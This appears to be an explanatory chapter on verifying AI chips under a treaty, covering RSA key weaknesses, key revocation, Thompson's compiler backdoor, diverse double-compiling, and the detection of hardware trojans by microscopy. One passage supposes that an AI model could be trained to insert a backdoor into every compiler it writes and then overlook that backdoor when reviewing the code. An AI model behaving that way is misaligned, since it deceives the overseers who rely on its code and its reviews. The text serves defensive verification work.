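An attacker may be able to impersonate a chip without stealing anything from it if the chip's signature scheme turns out to be weaker than its designers believed. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to use less computation to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys, which reveals their private halves. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы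 RSA* (Antipov, 2026) says that DeepMind cut the computation required by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion requests.

Those requests, which factoring does not need, are apparently for signatures from a device that holds the key. A certificate authority that expected to sign 100,000 certificates would notice four billion requests, but a state operating chips in its own building could send them as many as it liked.

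Another group had already shown in September that forging RSA signatures was practical with 1024-bit keys. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the technique also lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses.

Cryptographers had regarded 1024-bit RSA as obsolete for years, and Nvidia's GPU certificates use elliptic curves instead. But a large quantum computer could break both. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) describes the US timetable for retiring them, including a 2031 federal milestone for signatures. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in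 *Feds*, quote a separate NSA warning that organisations buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection may face "costly hardware replacement".

The replacement algorithms may weaken too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a chip that supported only HAWK would have had no other algorithm to switch to.

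A chip meant to last for years should support at least two algorithms that depend on different mathematical problems, and should derive each private key from its secret through a one-way function. Someone who broke one algorithm could then calculate that algorithm's private key but not the secret, so the chip could still safely derive a key for the other algorithm. The states would have to register the second key before the first algorithm was broken, because afterwards an attacker could forge the signature the chip would use to vouch for the second key.

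### Who may revoke a key

For a commercial GPU, the chipmaker decides whether to revoke a certificate. Under a treaty, the chipmaker's government could use that power as a sanction, for example by ordering the company to revoke a factory's certificate during a trade dispute.

Requiring several parties to agree would prevent this. Baker and colleagues suggest such a rule for enforcement actions in general, and threshold signing could implement it. But if both states had to approve every revocation, an operating state that had stolen a key from its own chip could block that key's revocation.

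Estonia's distinction between suspension and revocation offers a compromise. Either state could suspend a key on its own for, say, 14 days while engineers from both sides examined the server. Revoking the key permanently would require agreement from both states, or from one of them and a neutral third state. During the suspension, the server would stay switched off, but its missing attestations would not count as a violation. To prevent abuse, the treaty could limit each state to suspending 1% of the other's chips at a time unless it presented evidence of a wider theft.

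The states would also have to agree on what counts as evidence of a compromise. In 2017, the Estonian-language newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna reported the argument that a theoretical flaw did not justify revoking every affected card, but that the cards would have to be revoked if someone actually cracked one. That standard would be too strict for a treaty, because a state that had cracked a rival's verification system would keep it secret.

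None of these rules helps when nobody knows about the theft. If a stranger steals a key, the owner may notice two devices using it. But a state that operates a chip can copy its key and stop the real chip from using it, so that only one device appears. Changing attestation keys every few months limits how long a stolen key is useful, but only if the thief doesn't have the secret fused into the chip.

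### The standing of past attestations

Once a theft is discovered, the states also have to decide whether to trust attestations the key has already signed. They cannot rely on the date in an attestation, because a thief can write any date.

A dishonest state might even welcome doubt about whether its logs are genuine. Suppose inspectors are about to read logs, signed by the state's chips, that show a forbidden training run. The state announces that a thief has taken the attestation keys, asks for their revocation and says the thief forged the logs.

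Independent timestamps provide some protection. They could work like this:

1. Once an hour, the verifier hashes all the attestations it has received and combines the hashes into one, as a certificate log does.
2. It sends the combined hash to two timestamping services, one run by each state.
3. Each service adds the time, signs the result and publishes it.

If a thief takes a key on 10 March and signs an attestation dated 2 March, the hashes published on 2 March will not include it. The genuine attestations from that day will be there, and the thief cannot have made them because they existed eight days before the theft. An attestation that first appears in the log on 12 March could come from either the chip or the thief, and its timestamp, though accurate, doesn't show which.

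Often nobody knows exactly when a key was stolen. If inspectors found a server's seal intact on 1 February and broken on 1 May, they could safely rely only on attestations logged before 1 February. The treaty could also bar a state that reports its own keys stolen from disowning attestations logged before the last inspection that found the seals intact. If someone copied the key in the factory, the theft came before every attestation, so inspectors can't use timestamps to rule out forgery in any of them.

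Signature systems don't always include this protection. *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme* (Mets and Parsovs, 2019) shows that Estonian digital signatures do not reliably prove when someone signed. Someone checking a signature therefore can't confirm, as the law requires, that the certificate was valid at that moment.

Timestamps also depend on signatures and hash functions that may weaken. Before that happens, the states would have to log their old records again with newer algorithms.

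### Re-enrolling 100,000 chips

Suppose a flaw exposes the attestation keys of 100,000 chips but not their fused secrets. New firmware fixes the flaw and gives each chip a new key. The old keys can't be used to authenticate the new ones, so teams with engineers from both states have to visit every server, read the new public keys over a cable and sign certificates for them.

At eight chips per server, the site has 12,500 servers. Ten teams, each re-enrolling 100 servers a day, would need 12.5 days to finish. Over that time, the number of servers without a valid identity would fall steadily from 12,500 to zero. An operating state that misused every server until it was re-enrolled would gain as much computing as the whole site produces in about six days.

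The total time depends heavily on the assumed speed. A team that handles 100 servers in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which is realistic only if it works on many servers at once. If each chip took five minutes and the team handled chips one at a time, it would finish 12 servers a day and need about 1,040 team-days for the whole job.

Failed updates could also add more work than the original 125 team-days. If 3% of servers did not update properly, the same share that Microsoft still had left in August, that would be 375 servers. At half a day each, they would add about 188 team-days.

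If the flaw had also exposed the fused secrets, new firmware would not be enough. Replacing all 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, and the operating state would have to wait for a factory to make the replacements.

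## Hidden flaws passed on by compilers and chip design tools

New firmware can make a chip trustworthy again after its attestation key leaks only if the firmware does what its source code specifies. People read and approve source code, but the chip runs a binary file that a program called a compiler translates from it. Suppose two states read every line of the source code for some logging firmware and register the hash of the binary as its reference value. If the compiler had added a hidden function to that binary, every attestation would confirm that the chips were running the version with the hidden function.

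### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler can pass on a hidden flaw without leaving a trace in any source code, including its own. His argument starts from the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version of the compiler translates the next.

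He began with a harmless example. In the C language, \v stands for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. To add support for \v, a programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it once. After that, the source can define \v as \v and no longer mention 11, because the existing binary puts the number into every new compiler it builds.

A backdoor can survive in the same way:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler's source that detects when it is compiling the Unix login program. The compiler then makes the login program accept a secret password for any account.
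2. He adds code that detects when the compiler is compiling itself. The compiler then inserts both pieces of code into the new compiler.
3. He compiles this source with the old, honest compiler and installs the result.
4. He deletes both additions from the source.
5. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler, which adds the secret password to every login program it compiles.

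Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of an earlier operating system, Multics, and asked readers to help him find the document. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David Wheeler traces the idea to a 1974 evaluation by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who warned that in a compiler written in its own language, "the trap door can maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled". Wheeler adds that Thompson tried his version on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered the tool that displays a binary as readable instructions to hide the extra code.

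Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. That advice does little to help an inspecting state, which must deal with code written by people it distrusts.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin. Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its source code s and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A supposedly came from compiling s with an earlier copy of itself, the test works like this:

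1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. A corrupted compiler would pass this step too, but a failure shows that the testers have not reproduced the original conditions.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B₁.
3. Compile s again, this time with B₁. Call the result B₂.
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

If c(s, X) means the result of compiling s with X, the test is whether

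c(s, c(s, T)) = A

B₁ will not look like A, because T translates the source differently. But if A has no hidden code, both behave as s prescribes, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If A contains Thompson's code, it copies that code into its output when it compiles s. B₁ has no such code, so B₂ will differ from A.

Wheeler demonstrated this with two small compilers for the Lisp language, one of them deliberately corrupted:

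| Test | Honest compiler | Corrupted compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Compile a program that calculates factorials | Correct program | The same correct program |
| Compile a stand-in for a login program | Program prints "this is the correct login" | Program prints "this is the incorrect login" |
| Compare with the result of double-compiling | Identical | Different |

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the corruption, because the two compilers differed only on particular programs. Wheeler also applied the method to GCC, a large, widely used C compiler.

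The test assumes that T interprets the language as s requires, so s can't rely on special features that T lacks. The compiler must also be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Some file formats record the time of compilation, which is enough to make two untampered results differ. T, the computer and the comparison program must contain no hidden code that affects this test. T can be slow, and could even contain a backdoor aimed at something else.

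A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source. Someone still has to read the source, because a backdoor written there would still produce a match. A mismatch should be investigated, but it doesn't prove an attack.

To defeat the test, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same effect in T, usually without knowing which compiler the tester will choose. Wheeler notes that a defender can even write a compiler in secret to use as T. The test suits rival states because each can run it on its own premises with its own T, so neither has to accept the other's result. The chipmaker would have to give both states the source code of its firmware and compiler, but would not have to publish it.

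The states would also have to repeat the test for every release. An attacker could put malicious code into the source of version 2 and remove it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the backdoor could survive in version 3's binary, and someone who read only the sources of versions 1 and 3 would find nothing wrong.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach, called bootstrapping, is to start with a program small enough to check by hand and use it to build everything else. The GNU Guix project, which distributes free software, once started from about 250 megabytes of existing binaries, which its *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%* calls "practically non-auditable". By 2023 the project had reduced the starting program to 357 bytes. Its *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a chain of more than 22,000 packages that begins with that program.

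The tiny program, called hex0, converts pairs of typed digits into bytes and ignores comments. One line of its source consists of the digits 58 and a note naming the processor instruction they stand for. GNU Guix argues that such a binary can count as source code, because removing the comments from the source and converting the digits reproduces the binary exactly. At two digits per byte, the program is 714 digits long and would fit on a page.

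Hex0 builds a slightly more capable translator, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler. That compiler builds a small compiler called TinyCC, which builds an old version of GCC, which is then used to build newer ones. Each step has readable source, so a backdoor would have to be in that source or in the machine that runs the builds.

However, the machine still runs other binaries. In 2023, GNU Guix needed a 25-megabyte program, about 73,000 times the size of the seed, to manage the first builds. The project had also not yet found a way to include the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which the builds ran.

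### From firmware to circuits

Before the operating system loads, most computers also run software that their owners can't read. bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* recounts how the builders of an open-source laptop learned that no modern computer starts without several pieces of closed firmware.

An AI chip's first firmware would not expose a corrupted compiler's changes by measuring itself, because the compiler could make the firmware report the clean version's hash, which takes only a few dozen bytes to store. Wheeler describes a similar trick, where a computer runs a corrupted compiler but supplies a clean copy whenever someone tries to read it. He suggests shutting the machine down and reading its storage directly. A chip's first program is part of its circuitry, so reading it without relying on the chip may require examining the silicon.

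Software also translates the chip's design into a physical circuit layout. Engineers use a language that resembles a programming language to describe what the chip should do. Synthesis software turns this description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Place-and-route software then sets the position of each gate and the path of each wire, producing the layout that the foundry prints.

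Thompson's login trick would also work in chip design tools. Corrupted synthesis software could find the circuit that checks firmware signatures and add a few gates that accept any firmware containing a certain 128-bit number. Engineers testing a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit number. A hidden malicious change like this is called a hardware trojan.

### Attacks on chip design tools

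An attacker can target chip design software without working for the company that makes it. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) reports what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first complete attack on a chip design tool. The attacker supplies a circuit file that exploits a bug in the tool to run malicious code on the engineer's computer. The circuit itself contains nothing malicious, so checking the design doesn't reveal the attack. Chip designers regularly use circuit blocks from other companies, so a dishonest supplier could gain access to an engineer's computer this way and might then be able to corrupt the design tools.

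An attacker could also corrupt the software libraries inside the tools. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) examined ten open-source design tools. None opened a network connection or needed special privileges, but eight could run outside scripts or programs. The researchers then modelled how an attack on the software could lead to an attack on the chip, and counted 717 possible paths. Hardware trojans and backdoors were the largest group, with 216 paths.

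The 717 paths are combinations in a model, and the researchers rated only 60 highly feasible. More than half of those 60 involved disrupting systems or abusing access. Hashmat and colleagues carried out three attacks on a set of open-source tools, one each against the secrecy, integrity and availability of a design. These attacks show that the danger is practical for open-source tools, but commercial tools are closed-source, which makes them harder for outsiders to assess.

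An inspecting state that received the netlist could search it for suspicious gates, but current detectors may miss them. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes putting trojan-like patterns into rarely active parts of large netlists, where representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Public test circuits are much smaller than real chips, so a good score on them doesn't show that a detector would work on an AI chip.

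### Why running the tools again is difficult

Wheeler suggests repeating each step of a chip's design and comparing the results, if the tools are deterministic. Place-and-route software often isn't, because it typically makes random choices as it searches for a good arrangement. Two runs can therefore produce different layouts even if nobody has tampered with the tools. For example, *Fedora on Litex+RocketChip, Self-Hosting Demo* (2023), by Gabriel Somlo, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a build command that supplies a new random number each time. Somlo advises repeating the place-and-route stage until the circuit meets its timing requirements.

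Recording the random number would solve this for a small design. A large chip is harder because the software divides the work among many processors, and the result can depend on which finishes first. The work can also occupy tens of thousands of processor cores, so each repetition would take a lot of computing power.

Even the chip's designer may lack the information needed to repeat the process. Wheeler points out that designers license circuit blocks whose details they may not be allowed to see, and that foundries adjust layouts in ways they don't disclose. A treaty would have to require the chipmaker, its suppliers and the foundry to open their files.

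It is easier to check that the netlist does what the hardware description says than to reproduce the netlist exactly, because two netlists with different gates can both pass. Engineers already do this check after synthesis with equivalence-checking software. The inspecting state could run its own checker, which would have a good chance of finding the extra gates in the signature example.

The check covers only the logic. It would not detect a trojan in the hardware description itself, or a change in the wiring that leaks a key through power use. It also can't show that the foundry made the chip from that layout. Baker and colleagues say that matching a scanned chip to its hardware description is an unsolved problem.

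### A computer that can build its own circuits

In *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer* (2019), Somlo sets out to build a computer whose behaviour follows entirely from source code that anyone can read. The computer must also be able to run all the software needed to rebuild itself, including the compiler and the chip design tools.

In *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down* (2023), Somlo describes a computer built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. Open-source tools turned a processor design into a configuration file for the FPGA. The computer runs at 50 megahertz with 512 megabytes of memory, and Somlo calls it the slowest and most memory-constrained computer still able to start a recent version of Fedora Linux.

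In a recording of 4 hours and 45 minutes, the computer starts Linux, installs the design tools and builds a configuration file for its own circuit board. When Somlo loads the file, the board's lights blink as intended. But the file contains only a small test circuit, not the computer's own processor.

On a laptop, the test circuit takes about ten seconds to build and the full processor design takes about half an hour, or 180 times as long. The new computer took between 50 and 90 minutes to build the test circuit. At the same ratio, it would need roughly six to eleven days to build its own processor design, if it had enough memory.

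The loop also had gaps in its software. Somlo started from a version of Fedora that others had compiled, and built the Linux kernel on a simulated machine elsewhere. A larger FPGA would allow eight faster processor cores, but it needs the manufacturer's closed design tools.

Somlo acknowledges that the loop does not include the silicon. He argues that an FPGA still limits what a dishonest foundry can do, because the foundry doesn't know where the sensitive parts of the processor will end up. Random placement, which makes a layout hard to reproduce, also makes those locations harder to predict. An FPGA's regular grid of identical blocks is also easier to check under a microscope. He concludes that a malicious foundry could make the computer stop working but could not make it act against its owner while appearing to work.

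That conclusion is probably too strong. An FPGA also contains fixed circuits that load the configuration and handle input and output, and the foundry knows where those are. A trojan there might copy the configuration or leak data without finding the processor. Somlo has made the foundry's task much harder, but an inspecting state would still need to examine those fixed circuits.

An FPGA this slow can't replace an AI chip, though it could run a small verifier.

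### Whether independent tools end the regress

Each check runs on a machine built with earlier tools, which would themselves need checking, so in principle the regress has no end. But a backdoor has to recognise its target, and a computer made in 1995 is very unlikely to contain code that recognises a compiler written in 2026. Wheeler suggests making the test more diverse by using much older systems and different types of processor. To defeat it, an attacker would have had to corrupt all of them in compatible ways, years before knowing which ones the tester would pick.

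This argument depends on the tools being independent. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any one of three tools. If the tools are independent, the chance of corrupting all three is 0.1%. If they also share a library that the attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting, the chance of corrupting all three rises to about 5%.

Chip design tools share libraries. Hashmat and colleagues found that more than 90% of the functions built into Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, came from outside libraries. One of those libraries, CUDD, also appears in OpenSTA, which checks a circuit's timing. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the commercial market, and Cadence has said that its products include open-source software.

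The scarcity of suppliers is a serious objection for chips but a weaker one for compilers, since a state can write a basic compiler of its own. Even for chips, two rival states don't need many suppliers, because each could check the netlist with a tool written by its own engineers. A trojan would then have to get past both tools, which the two governments would have strong reasons to keep separate. Such a tool, called an equivalence checker, is also a much smaller project than a complete set of design tools for a leading AI chip.

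### Compilers and proofs written by AI

By 2026, AI models could write a working compiler at low cost, which makes it easier to get a second compiler for Wheeler's test. The second compiler can be slow and only has to handle the features that the suspect compiler's source uses. A state could have a model write a new one for each test and keep it secret until the test was over.

Different AI models may be less independent than they look, because they have learned from much of the same public code, including the source of existing compilers, and a few companies make the strongest ones. An innocent mistake copied into both compilers would rarely produce a false pass, because they would have to go wrong in exactly the same way on the same source. The more serious danger is a model that someone has trained to put a particular backdoor into every compiler it writes. If such a model wrote both the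 suspect compiler and the second compiler, the results might match even though both were corrupted.

Unlike Thompson's, this backdoor would start in source code that engineers can read. But if they asked the same model to review the code, it might overlook what it had been trained to insert. Each state should therefore use a model it controls, or at least review the code with a different one. The engineers also have to compile the new compiler with an existing one, and the new compiler could inherit a backdoor from the old one.

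AI-written proofs require less trust in the model. A formal proof shows by strict logical steps that a program meets a stated requirement, and a proof checker tests each step. A sound checker rejects a false proof even if a dishonest model wrote it. By 2009, researchers had proved that CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, translates programs correctly. Wheeler proposed using such compilers as the second compiler in his test. AI can reduce the labour of producing the proofs.

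The states then depend on the proof checker, which can be small enough for each of them to write its own. They also depend on having proved the right property. A proof that firmware never runs unsigned code would be valid even if the firmware left forbidden training runs out of its log. Engineers from both states would have to read the requirement being proved themselves and agree that it covered everything the treaty needed.

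## Examining the silicon itself

A proof that a chip's design is sound is worth little if the foundry made something else. An inspecting state therefore needs to check both that the chip matches the design its maker disclosed and that the design is free of backdoors.

If the designer puts the 128-bit firmware backdoor into the hardware description and the foundry manufactures the design faithfully, engineers from the inspecting state could photograph every transistor and wire in the chip and find no difference from the layout files, because the files contain the backdoor too. To find it, someone has to read the design and work out what each part is for.

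Most published work on chip inspection covers only the first question, because researchers assume a company that trusts its own engineers and worries about its foundry. Baker and colleagues note that a state that also distrusts the designer has to check the design for backdoors as well.

### Taking a chip apart

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware. The usual way to recover a chip's circuit destroys the chip:

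1. Engineers remove the package, usually with acid.
2. They often cut through one chip to see how thick each layer is and what it contains.
3. On another chip, they strip off the layers one at a time by etching, polishing or firing ions at the surface.
4. They photograph each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, which takes many small overlapping pictures, and software joins these together.
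5. Software marks the transistors, the wires and the vias, which are vertical connections between layers.
6. Software follows the connections from layer to layer and produces a netlist, which the engineers can compare with the chipmaker's.

Each step can introduce errors. A speck of dust can hide a connection, and uneven polishing can erase part of a layer, so a perfect result requires several copies of the same chip. Software that works well on pictures of one chip often fails on pictures of another.

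The published work also concentrates on old chips, mostly from manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on FinFETs, the type of transistor in the H100, and none on the newer type that chipmakers introduced around 2022. Government laboratories may be well ahead of the published work, since the equipment costs millions of dollars and national security agencies are among its main users. Their secrecy could help deter cheating, because a state planning to alter a chip can't know which changes a rival's laboratory would miss.

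### Forty planted changes

Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), tested how well inspectors can find changes to a chip when they have its layout files. The four chips they used came from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A "red team" altered the files rather than the chips, so that each genuine chip differed from its files in ten places.

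The changes involved cells, small standard blocks of transistors that each perform one operation. In four places, each chip had a working cell where the files showed only filler. In six places, it had a different cell from the one in the files.

A "blue team" removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. Its software searched for vias where the files showed filler, and compared each working cell with others that had the same label.

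| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Area photographed | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours |

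Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and a person could check 517 false alarms by eye. But all three misses were on the newest chip, which is still several generations older than the H100. Puschner and colleagues also assumed that the original layout had no backdoors, so their results concern only the first question.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same pictures. It identified each type of cell by the positions of its vias, averaged over up to 50 examples to remove noise. This method found all 24 replaced cells. It cut the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91, but raised them from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, where it mistook bright blemishes for vias.

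They also found a more serious problem in the 28-nanometre chip, where some inverters and buffers had vias in exactly the same places, so the method could not tell them apart. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, while a buffer passes the signal on unchanged. The red team had chosen its replacements at random, but a skilled attacker would choose pairs like these.

To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, a backdoor for a small processor. Exchanging inverters and buffers in two places, with no new wiring, would give every program the highest privileges.

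Better microscopes alone would probably not solve this, because the cells looked more alike in the newest process. But designers can avoid the cells that cause confusion. Leaving out nine types made the 28-nanometre processor only 0.013% larger. An attacker could still use those types, but they would stand out because no legitimate cell in the design would resemble them. A treaty could require designers to leave out such cells in future chips, though this would not help with chips already in data centres.

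### Altered dopants

Some trojans don't change any visible shape. Chipmakers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *CRESS* (2026) describes an attack that Becker and colleagues published in 2013, in which the foundry changes only the mask that determines where the dopants go. In one version, the altered transistors make the chip's power use reveal an encryption key. Ordinary electron microscopy doesn't show the change.

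Another version alters 4 of the 32 transistors in each of a few flip-flops, which each store one bit. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), the altered chip still passes a conventional built-in self-test. A foundry that fixed enough bits in a chip's random number generator at constant values this way could guess the device keys the chip generates.

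Special microscopy methods can reveal altered dopants. Dorschel and colleagues cite 2014 work by Sugawara and colleagues that made differences in doping visible under an electron microscope. *CRESS* lists a related technique, passive voltage contrast, in which parts of a stripped chip look brighter or darker depending on how they charge under the electron beam. Dorschel and colleagues expect that taking uniformly good images of this kind across a whole chip would be difficult and expensive. An inspecting state might therefore use these methods only on the circuits that generate and store keys.

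### A trigger made from a capacitor

A trojan that waits for a secret number needs logic gates to recognise that number. The A2 attack, which Yang, Hicks and colleagues published in 2016, instead uses a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and the charge leaks away between switches. If the wire switches often enough, the charge builds up far enough to flip a stored bit that gives the attacker's program control of the processor.

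As a toy example, suppose each switch adds 5 units of charge, up to 2 units leak away per clock cycle, and the trojan acts at 100. An ordinary program that switches the wire once every ten cycles never accumulates charge, because all 5 units leak away before the next switch. The attacker's program switches the wire every cycle, gains a net 3 units per cycle and reaches 100 after 34 cycles. Engineers who never ran such a program would see a chip that worked normally.

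The trigger can be about as small as a single cell, but unlike altered dopants, it has a shape. Baker and colleagues take the A2 research to suggest that inspectors might find such trojans by removing layers from a limited part of the chip. Inspectors would have to look for components that aren't in any netlist, as well as for wrong logic. The blue team found all 16 added cells in the 2023 test, which is encouraging because an A2 trigger also has to occupy space that should hold only filler.

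*Trojan Awakener* (2021) proposes imaging the logic states inside a chip with a laser, which could reveal a dormant trojan before anyone triggers it.

### Looking inside with X-rays

X-rays can pass through a chip, so they can be used to image it in three dimensions without removing its layers. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which a beam illuminates overlapping spots and software reconstructs the image from how the X-rays scatter. Ptychography usually requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays.

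In *Chip Scan* (2020), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues used ptychography to image a chip with 16-nanometre FinFETs. They confirmed that the connections in part of one wiring layer matched the layout file, and their software found a false pattern they had planted in the file. Scanning a square 300 micrometres wide took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nanometres, while scanning a circle 40 micrometres across took 60 hours at 19 nanometres. They wrote that the same microscope could also detect dopants using X-ray fluorescence.

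According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024), its researchers have since reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, but on a sample less than 5 micrometres wide that they had to cut out of the chip. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that high-resolution X-ray methods are still too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. A new synchrotron in China could do similar work. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometres there, though on a test chart and not yet on a chip.

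A laboratory can also image a chip without a synchrotron if it accepts lower resolution. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, compared with 240 hours using their previous detector. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres. They first thinned the chip until only six circuit layers remained, so it probably no longer worked.

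### From a speck to an AI chip

An H100's main piece of silicon measures 814 square millimetres, far larger than any of these samples. Nvidia doesn't appear to publish the size of its security processors, so the table uses an assumed size of 1 square millimetre for the security block. The times in the table are scaled up from the measured ones, for one machine running continuously.

| Method | Measured | Security block, 1 mm² | Whole H100, 814 mm² |
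|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, one layer of a 28 nm chip | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours | 37 hours | 3.5 years |
| Synchrotron X-rays at 500 nm | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | 2 weeks | 31 years |
| Synchrotron X-rays at 19 nm | 0.0013 mm² in 60 hours | 5.4 years | 4,400 years |

The electron microscope figures are optimistic for an H100. Its features are much smaller, and halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the imaging time. The figures also cover only one layer, but recovering the full netlist requires imaging every layer.

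Holler and colleagues predicted that brighter sources and better optics could eventually make X-ray scans much faster, covering a square millimetre in under 30 hours at 50-nanometre resolution. That resolution would still be too coarse to separate the finest wires in an H100.

Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up destructive examination by working in parallel. For a chip with 100 layers, engineers could strip 100 copies down, each to a different layer, and photograph them all at the same time. They could also point several electron beams at each layer. For the assumed security block, 100 microscopes would need 37 hours plus preparation, compared with about 22 weeks for a single microscope.

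This shortcut works well if all the copies are identical. If the foundry altered only 1% of its chips, the engineers would probably strip the one altered copy down to a layer where the trojan doesn't show. If the trojan were visible on 5 of 100 layers, they would have only a 5% chance of seeing it.

They also suggest scanning only certain parts, such as the security block. But they warn that a root of trust could be a decoy, a working circuit that the rest of the chip ignores. Inspectors would therefore have to trace the connections from the block to what it is supposed to control.

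### How many chips to open

Examination destroys the chip, so inspectors can open only a sample. Let f be the fraction of chips that someone has altered, d the probability that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they examine one, and n the number they examine. For a random sample from a large batch, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

| Fraction altered, f | Chance of recognising an altered chip, d | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
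|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 100% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 70%, the blue team's overall rate at 28 nm | About 430 |
| 1% | 5%, as in the example with 100 copies | About 6,000 |
| Any | 0% | No number is enough |

At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 300 chips would cost $9 million and 3,000 would cost $90 million. Photographing one layer of the security block in 300 chips would take ten microscopes about 46 days.

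The formula assumes that each altered chip gives the inspectors an independent chance of finding the trojan. This is reasonable if they miss a trojan because of dust, which will fall somewhere else on the next chip. If they miss it because two cells look identical, they will miss it in every chip, so d is zero however large the sample.

A foundry that changes a mask alters every chip printed with it. If it used the mask for the whole production run, f would be 100%, and inspectors who could recognise the trojan would need only one chip. To alter only 1% of the chips, the foundry would have to run a separate batch. Sampling is most useful against this kind of selective cheating, provided the operating state doesn't choose the samples.

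Sampling can't catch a chip that someone alters or swaps after inspectors choose the sample. If someone had altered one chip in a batch of 100,000 beforehand, a sample of 300 would have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

Missing one altered H100 may be acceptable, because a single chip would add almost nothing to a forbidden training run. It would matter far more to miss an altered security module at a certificate authority, because that module could sign any number of false certificates.

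### What the chipmaker would have to disclose

To check whether a chip matches its design, inspectors need the layout files for every part they examine. They also need details of the foundry's standard cells and any adjustments it made to the layout. To look for backdoors in the design, they need the netlist, a readable hardware description and the contents of the chip's read-only memory, along with engineers who can explain them.

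Chipmakers guard this information closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that chipmakers could publish the relevant parts of their designs, build those parts from open-source components, or disclose them through technology that keeps the design files confidential. With the last option, a computer might compare the design files with the inspectors' pictures and reveal only whether they match. But both states would then have to trust that computer, which brings back the original problem. Baker and colleagues also note that thieves have reportedly stolen much of the leading AI chip designs already, which may limit the harm from disclosing them.

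An open-source security block would probably be the easiest to negotiate, because a chipmaker's most valuable secrets are likely to be in the circuits that do the AI calculations. Engineers from both states could study the block for years before the foundry made it, and formal proofs are more realistic for a small block than for a whole AI chip. The foundry would still have to disclose its standard cells.

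But some checks would need information about the rest of the chip. A dishonest designer could understate how fast a chip computes, so that its owner could do more training than the treaty allowed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip's speed with that of known chips, or scanning the circuits to work out how many operations they can perform per clock cycle. For an H100, the second method would mean examining the circuits that Nvidia has most reason to keep secret.

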